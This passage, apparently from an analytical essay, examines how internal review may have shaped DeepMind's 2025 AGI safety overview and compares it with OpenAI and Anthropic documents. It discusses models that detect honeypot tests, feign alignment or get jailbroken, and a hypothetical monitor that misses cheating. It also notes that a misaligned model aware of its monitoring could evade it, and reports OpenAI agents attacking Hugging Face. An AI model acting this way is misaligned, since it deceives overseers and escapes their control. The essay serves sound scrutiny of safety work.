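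None of the authors seems to have explained publicly how the company cleared the overview. Samuel Albanie came closest in an interview with Filan (2025), episode 45 of the podcast AXRP, where he said one aim was to expose the plan to criticism, including from within the company. He seems to have meant scientific criticism, and the acknowledgements thank only researchers for comments on a draft. Lawyers or communications staff may also have read it without being named, since authors rarely thank them.

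Albanie, who mostly worked on the assumptions, said he and his colleagues wrote one part of that section in late 2024. Publication followed several months later. Review could explain some of the delay, but so could getting 30 people to agree on a text.

In the interview, Albanie thought the paper mentioned 2030 only as an illustration, until Filan read him a passage that explicitly adopts a five-year horizon. Albanie was a main contributor to that section and still misremembered its wording, which suggests that an outsider could easily mistake accidental wording for a deliberate choice.

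### Equivalents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI makes a similar statement of its general position in *How we think about safety and alignment*, an undated web page that it calls a "current snapshot" of its principles. The company writes there that it is not certain everything it believes is correct.

OpenAI's newer *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is more specific. It admits that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and that the company paused access to the model. OpenAI's *Research and releases* also lists a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra and a framework for disclosing misalignment, with six initial reports. Documents like these give more detail about particular models than DeepMind's general plan does.

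Anthropic's broadest statement is its 2023 essay on its core views about AI safety. Shah and colleagues say the work most similar to theirs is a 2023 discussion by Anthropic, presumably that essay, but that they put much more emphasis on monitoring, security and training models to behave well in unfamiliar situations.

Anthropic's revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy show how a company's promises can soften in public. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the first version often said "we commit", and that later versions replaced many of these statements with something weaker. Wiblin added that the third version mostly dropped the term. Shah thought the strong wording had been a mistake, because the best safety measures change as research advances. Readers can compare the versions of Anthropic's policy, but no earlier draft of DeepMind's overview seems to be public.

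### Why an overview attracts more review

An overview states the company's views, so its reviewers have to ask whether the company can endorse every sentence. DeepMind could not easily distance itself from a document it had announced as its own views.

An overview also gives each department more to object to than a paper on one experiment, which might interest only one or two of them. In DeepMind's overview, security staff would have an interest in the discussion of how thieves might steal a model. Privacy lawyers would have questions about the suggestion that developers could ask users of dangerous models for government identification and examine their past queries. Product managers might dislike the suggestion that a ban on VPNs, services that hide a user's location, may be necessary. Policy staff would consider the introduction's sentence about regulation, and communications staff would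 notice the prediction that very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030.

Outsiders can also quote an overview against the company. Shah and colleagues write that "our approach dictates creating a detailed argument" for why a set of safeguards against misuse is sufficient. After an accident, a plaintiff could ask Google to produce that argument for the model involved. A regulator could ask why Google had not adopted a safeguard that its own researchers recommended. Nobody seems to have used this overview in either way, but a careful lawyer would consider the possibility before publication.

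The research behind an overview may also have gone through review. Shah and colleagues favour methods that already have empirical support, and they rely partly on work published by OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose the company with the imaginary coding assistant publishes four papers on its monitor and blocks a fifth about cheating the monitor missed. Another team then writes the company's overview, cites the four papers accurately and concludes that monitors catch most serious cheating. The overview is misleading even though nobody edited it. Carlini's difficulties at DeepMind suggest that this could happen in practice, though nobody is known to have identified a missing paper that Shah and colleagues should have cited.

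A reviewer can check a one-page announcement word by word but will probably read 108 technical pages less closely, especially pages that don't mention products by name. Some frank statements may have survived review because nobody outside the research team thought much about them.

### Five explanations for one sentence

When an overview is vague or silent about something, there are at least five possible reasons, and more than one may apply.

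| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' judgement | The authors believed the wording was right or the subject was irrelevant | The same opinion in work they published independently |
| Ignorance | The authors did not know any more | Internal records that contain no better answer |
| Dangerous detail | Someone left out information that would help an attacker | An outside expert who has read the full text and agrees |
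| Review | A reviewer wanted a change to protect the company | Drafts and comments from before the change |
| Self-censorship | The authors expected an objection and avoided the subject | Anonymous accounts from the authors, or their early notes |

Outsiders have few of the documents they would need to decide between these explanations, but they can rule some out, as four passages from DeepMind's overview show.

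### An admission about measuring misalignment

Near the end of the paper, Shah and colleagues write that reliable methods for assessing how misaligned a model is "are currently not available". They discuss one possible method, a "honeypot", which gives a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave and records what it does. A model might detect the trap and behave well, or it might misbehave only in rare circumstances that the testers didn't think to try.

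The simplest explanation is that the authors meant what they wrote. Shah made a similar point in his own name when he told 80,000 Hours that the good behaviour of current models is not much evidence of how future ones will behave. He expects the hardest problems to appear when AI systems make arguments that people cannot follow.

A reviewer could still have made the admission more comfortable for Google, since it refers to "a model" rather than Gemini. An earlier draft might have read, "We cannot reliably tell how misaligned Gemini is." The published sentence implies the same thing, but a journalist could much more easily make a headline from the version that names Gemini. Readers cannot know whether such a sentence was ever written without seeing the drafts.

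The admission would also be of little use as marketing, because it reveals a gap in the company's ability to check its own work. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, mentions that some people regard AI companies' warnings about dangerously powerful AI as an elaborate form of marketing, and such warnings can make the product sound impressive. But that cynical explanation fits dramatic predictions better than it fits this admission.

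Later events support another of the paper's admissions. Shah and colleagues call interpretability research "still quite nascent" and write that researchers cannot yet use it to check whether a model is only pretending to be aligned. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that December that his DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and would instead work on methods it could test against practical safety goals. Nanda also co-wrote the overview, so his team's change of direction makes it more likely that the doubts in April were sincere.

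### A warning about regulation

The introduction contains a more political claim, that "premature mitigations and regulations can often backfire." The claim is heavily hedged, because a premature measure is by definition too early and "can often" leaves the frequency unclear.

Shah and colleagues support the claim with airline deregulation, which they say brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But deregulation in the United States removed controls on fares and routes, while the government continued to regulate safety. The example is therefore weak evidence about whether early safety rules for AI would backfire.

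A clearer sentence about regulation would not help an attacker, so the risk of misuse does not justify the vagueness here. But Google's policy staff had an obvious interest in a warning against early rules and might have suggested or strengthened it. The authors might also have worded the passage cautiously because they expected policy staff to read it.

But the authors use the sentence to explain why developers should deal with most risks by releasing a technology gradually and fixing problems as they appear. They write that this approach is inadequate for severe harms, which call for precautions in advance. That conclusion would hardly have satisfied policy staff who wanted a general case against regulation.

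Shah has defended a similar position when speaking for himself. He gave 80,000 Hours an example of a safety commitment that would have backfired. Two or three years earlier, some people had wanted developers to train models on more writing about AI safety, so that the models could help with the research. Researchers now tend to favour removing such writing, partly because it describes malicious AIs that a model could learn to imitate. A company that had promised to include it would be stuck with a bad policy.

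The general idea therefore most likely came from the authors' own judgement, though the airline example may not have. Earlier drafts would help settle this, as would any submission to legislators in which Google used the same example before the authors did.

### The exclusion of superintelligence

Shah and colleagues write that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would have capabilities "that our approach does not address", and they leave it to later research. They also set aside goal drift, in which a model changes its ideas about the world while reasoning and ends up with different goals from the ones its developers trained into it.

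A communications officer might prefer not to publish a plan for controlling superintelligence, because it would draw attention to how dangerous the company thinks its future products could be. The published text is not very reassuring either, since it shows that DeepMind has no specific plan for the most powerful systems it can imagine, except to have aligned AI systems help align their successors.

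There is good evidence that the authors chose this limit themselves. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a forum post with a transcript of his interview, Shah says his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. Albanie similarly told Filan that the team would very probably have to revise its plan within that period.

The reasons for excluding goal drift are more open to suspicion because they depend partly on how companies design their models. Shah and colleagues argue that current architectures limit how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do internally, so goal drift may not become a serious danger without a major change in design. If DeepMind had been working on such a change in April 2025, the authors might have known that the danger was closer than they could admit. A reviewer would then have had a commercial reason to keep any hint of the new design out of the paper.

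No public evidence shows that this happened, and the authors' later actions suggest that it didn't. In their September 2026 essay, Shah and Anca Dragan, another of the overview's authors, proposed limits on unreadable reasoning. They took up the subject around the time that reports about Astra made it urgent, which fits their stated policy of deferring a risk until there was more evidence. The dates of DeepMind's internal architecture projects would be a better test, but only the company has them.

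### Missing facts about model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The overview therefore has a section on protecting weights, which is one of the places where a reader would most expect facts about Google.

The section mostly describes good practice. Only people who need the weights should have access, and only for as long as they need it. Staff should use security keys, and other software should reach the weights only through a narrow, well-defended interface. Shah and colleagues also describe processors that keep a model encrypted even while it runs. They write that using these processors throughout training would require larger changes to infrastructure and make engineers' work harder.

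Readers do not learn how many people could access Gemini's weights in 2025, which of these measures Google had adopted, or whether it had ever detected an attempted theft. One sentence, in the present tense, describes a "dedicated team" that continuously supervises access. It seems to be about DeepMind, but in context it could describe how any developer should work.

Security is a strong explanation for some of these omissions, since a thief could use information about which defences are missing and which employees to target. It does not explain all of them, because Google could have said that it had adopted most of the measures, or that an outside firm had tested them, without helping anyone break in.

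Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the omission. An alignment researcher may know little about the company's security, but whoever wrote the security section could presumably have asked. It is quite plausible that a cautious reviewer removed the information, since an admission that Google had not yet adopted a recommended defence would look terrible after a theft. The authors could also have foreseen that objection and left the information out themselves.

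Another, more mundane possibility is that an accurate account of Google's security would have needed ten pages of qualifications in a paper that was already very long. Shah once gave a similar reason for using a research example in a public post to illustrate a point that mattered more for decisions inside the company. He wrote in a forum comment that real internal decisions are hard to describe cleanly in a single sentence.

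In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed a rule on access to weights and marked the part of the passage it withheld. DeepMind's section has no such marks, so readers cannot tell whether anyone removed anything. An outside assessor who had seen Google's security arrangements could narrow down the explanations by saying whether a fuller public account would have been dangerous.

### What overviews are good for

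Despite these gaps, overviews give outsiders information they would struggle to gather themselves. The authors know which methods engineers have tried on large models and which are too expensive or unreliable to use. When 30 of them rank some approaches above others, the ranking is informative even if they cannot publish all the evidence for it.

DeepMind's overview also includes admissions that a public relations department would have left out. Shah and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that trick it into ignoring its safety training. They note that researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on a similar weakness in image-recognition software without solving it. Clark, who works at Anthropic, praised DeepMind for its honesty about the challenge of misalignment. Praise from a competitor is some evidence of candor, though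 Anthropic also benefits when other companies treat the problem as serious.

Writing an overview can improve the plan. Albanie told Filan that writing the paper had made him examine previously implicit assumptions and ask when the team should abandon them. The published paper includes some of that work. For example, Shah and colleagues write that many of their plans will no longer be appropriate if a new way of building AI replaces the current one, a claim readers can check against events.

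Outsiders can also argue with a position once a company has written it down. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi praised the detail in OpenAI's overview but rejected the lesson it drew from past progress. He argued that if a company waits to see the effects of a technology improving this quickly, it will respond too late. He also disputed what people should learn from the launch of GPT-2.

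Companies have good reasons to leave some things out. One is the risk from thieves. Another, which Shah mentioned to 80,000 Hours, is that future models may be trained on published safety plans, and a misaligned model that knows exactly how its developer monitors it can evade that monitoring more easily. This could justify keeping the details of a particular monitor private, but not its overall failure rate.

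### Checks for a reader

A reader without access to drafts can still test an overview in several ways:

1. Look for a disclaimer. If the authors say that the views are their own, the company is less committed to them. DeepMind's overview has no disclaimer on its title page or in its introduction or acknowledgements, and the company promoted it as its own position. Interviews in which the authors speak for themselves are therefore worth reading alongside it.
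2. Look for marked redactions or a redaction summary statement. A marked gap at least shows where to ask a question. If there are no marks, the company may have removed nothing, or it may have removed things without saying so.
3. Notice who is supposed to act. "We have tested" describes something the company did, "we will" is a promise, and "developers could" is neither. In their section on restricting access, Shah and colleagues write that "AI developers could" vet users as banks do. This does not tell readers whether Google was doing so.
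4. Compare the date with events. OpenAI published its overview on long-horizon models on 20 July 2026, one day before it announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anyone reading it a week later needed both documents.
5. Search for narrower papers by the same people. Shah's list of forum posts includes one, from November 2025, about a training method that limits jailbreaks and flattery in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A paper like this can supply facts about a named product that the overview left out. An earlier post on the list reports negative results from one interpretability method, which is some evidence that the team publishes disappointments.
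6. Compare the overview with what outsiders found, starting with METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Google's internal AI agents. Shah recommended AI Lab Watch to 80,000 Hours, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman, who reads companies' safety documents closely enough to judge them by individual sentences. Shah did not agree with all its conclusions, and a scorecard based on public documents cannot detect a practice that a company never mentions.
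7. Ask the authors a narrow question. "Was this reviewed?" will probably get a yes and little else. It is more useful to ask whether anyone outside the research team requested the removal of a result, or whether an earlier draft said which of the recommended safeguards were already in use. An author may be unable to answer, but a clear "no" from someone willing to be named would be better evidence than anything a reader could infer from the wording.
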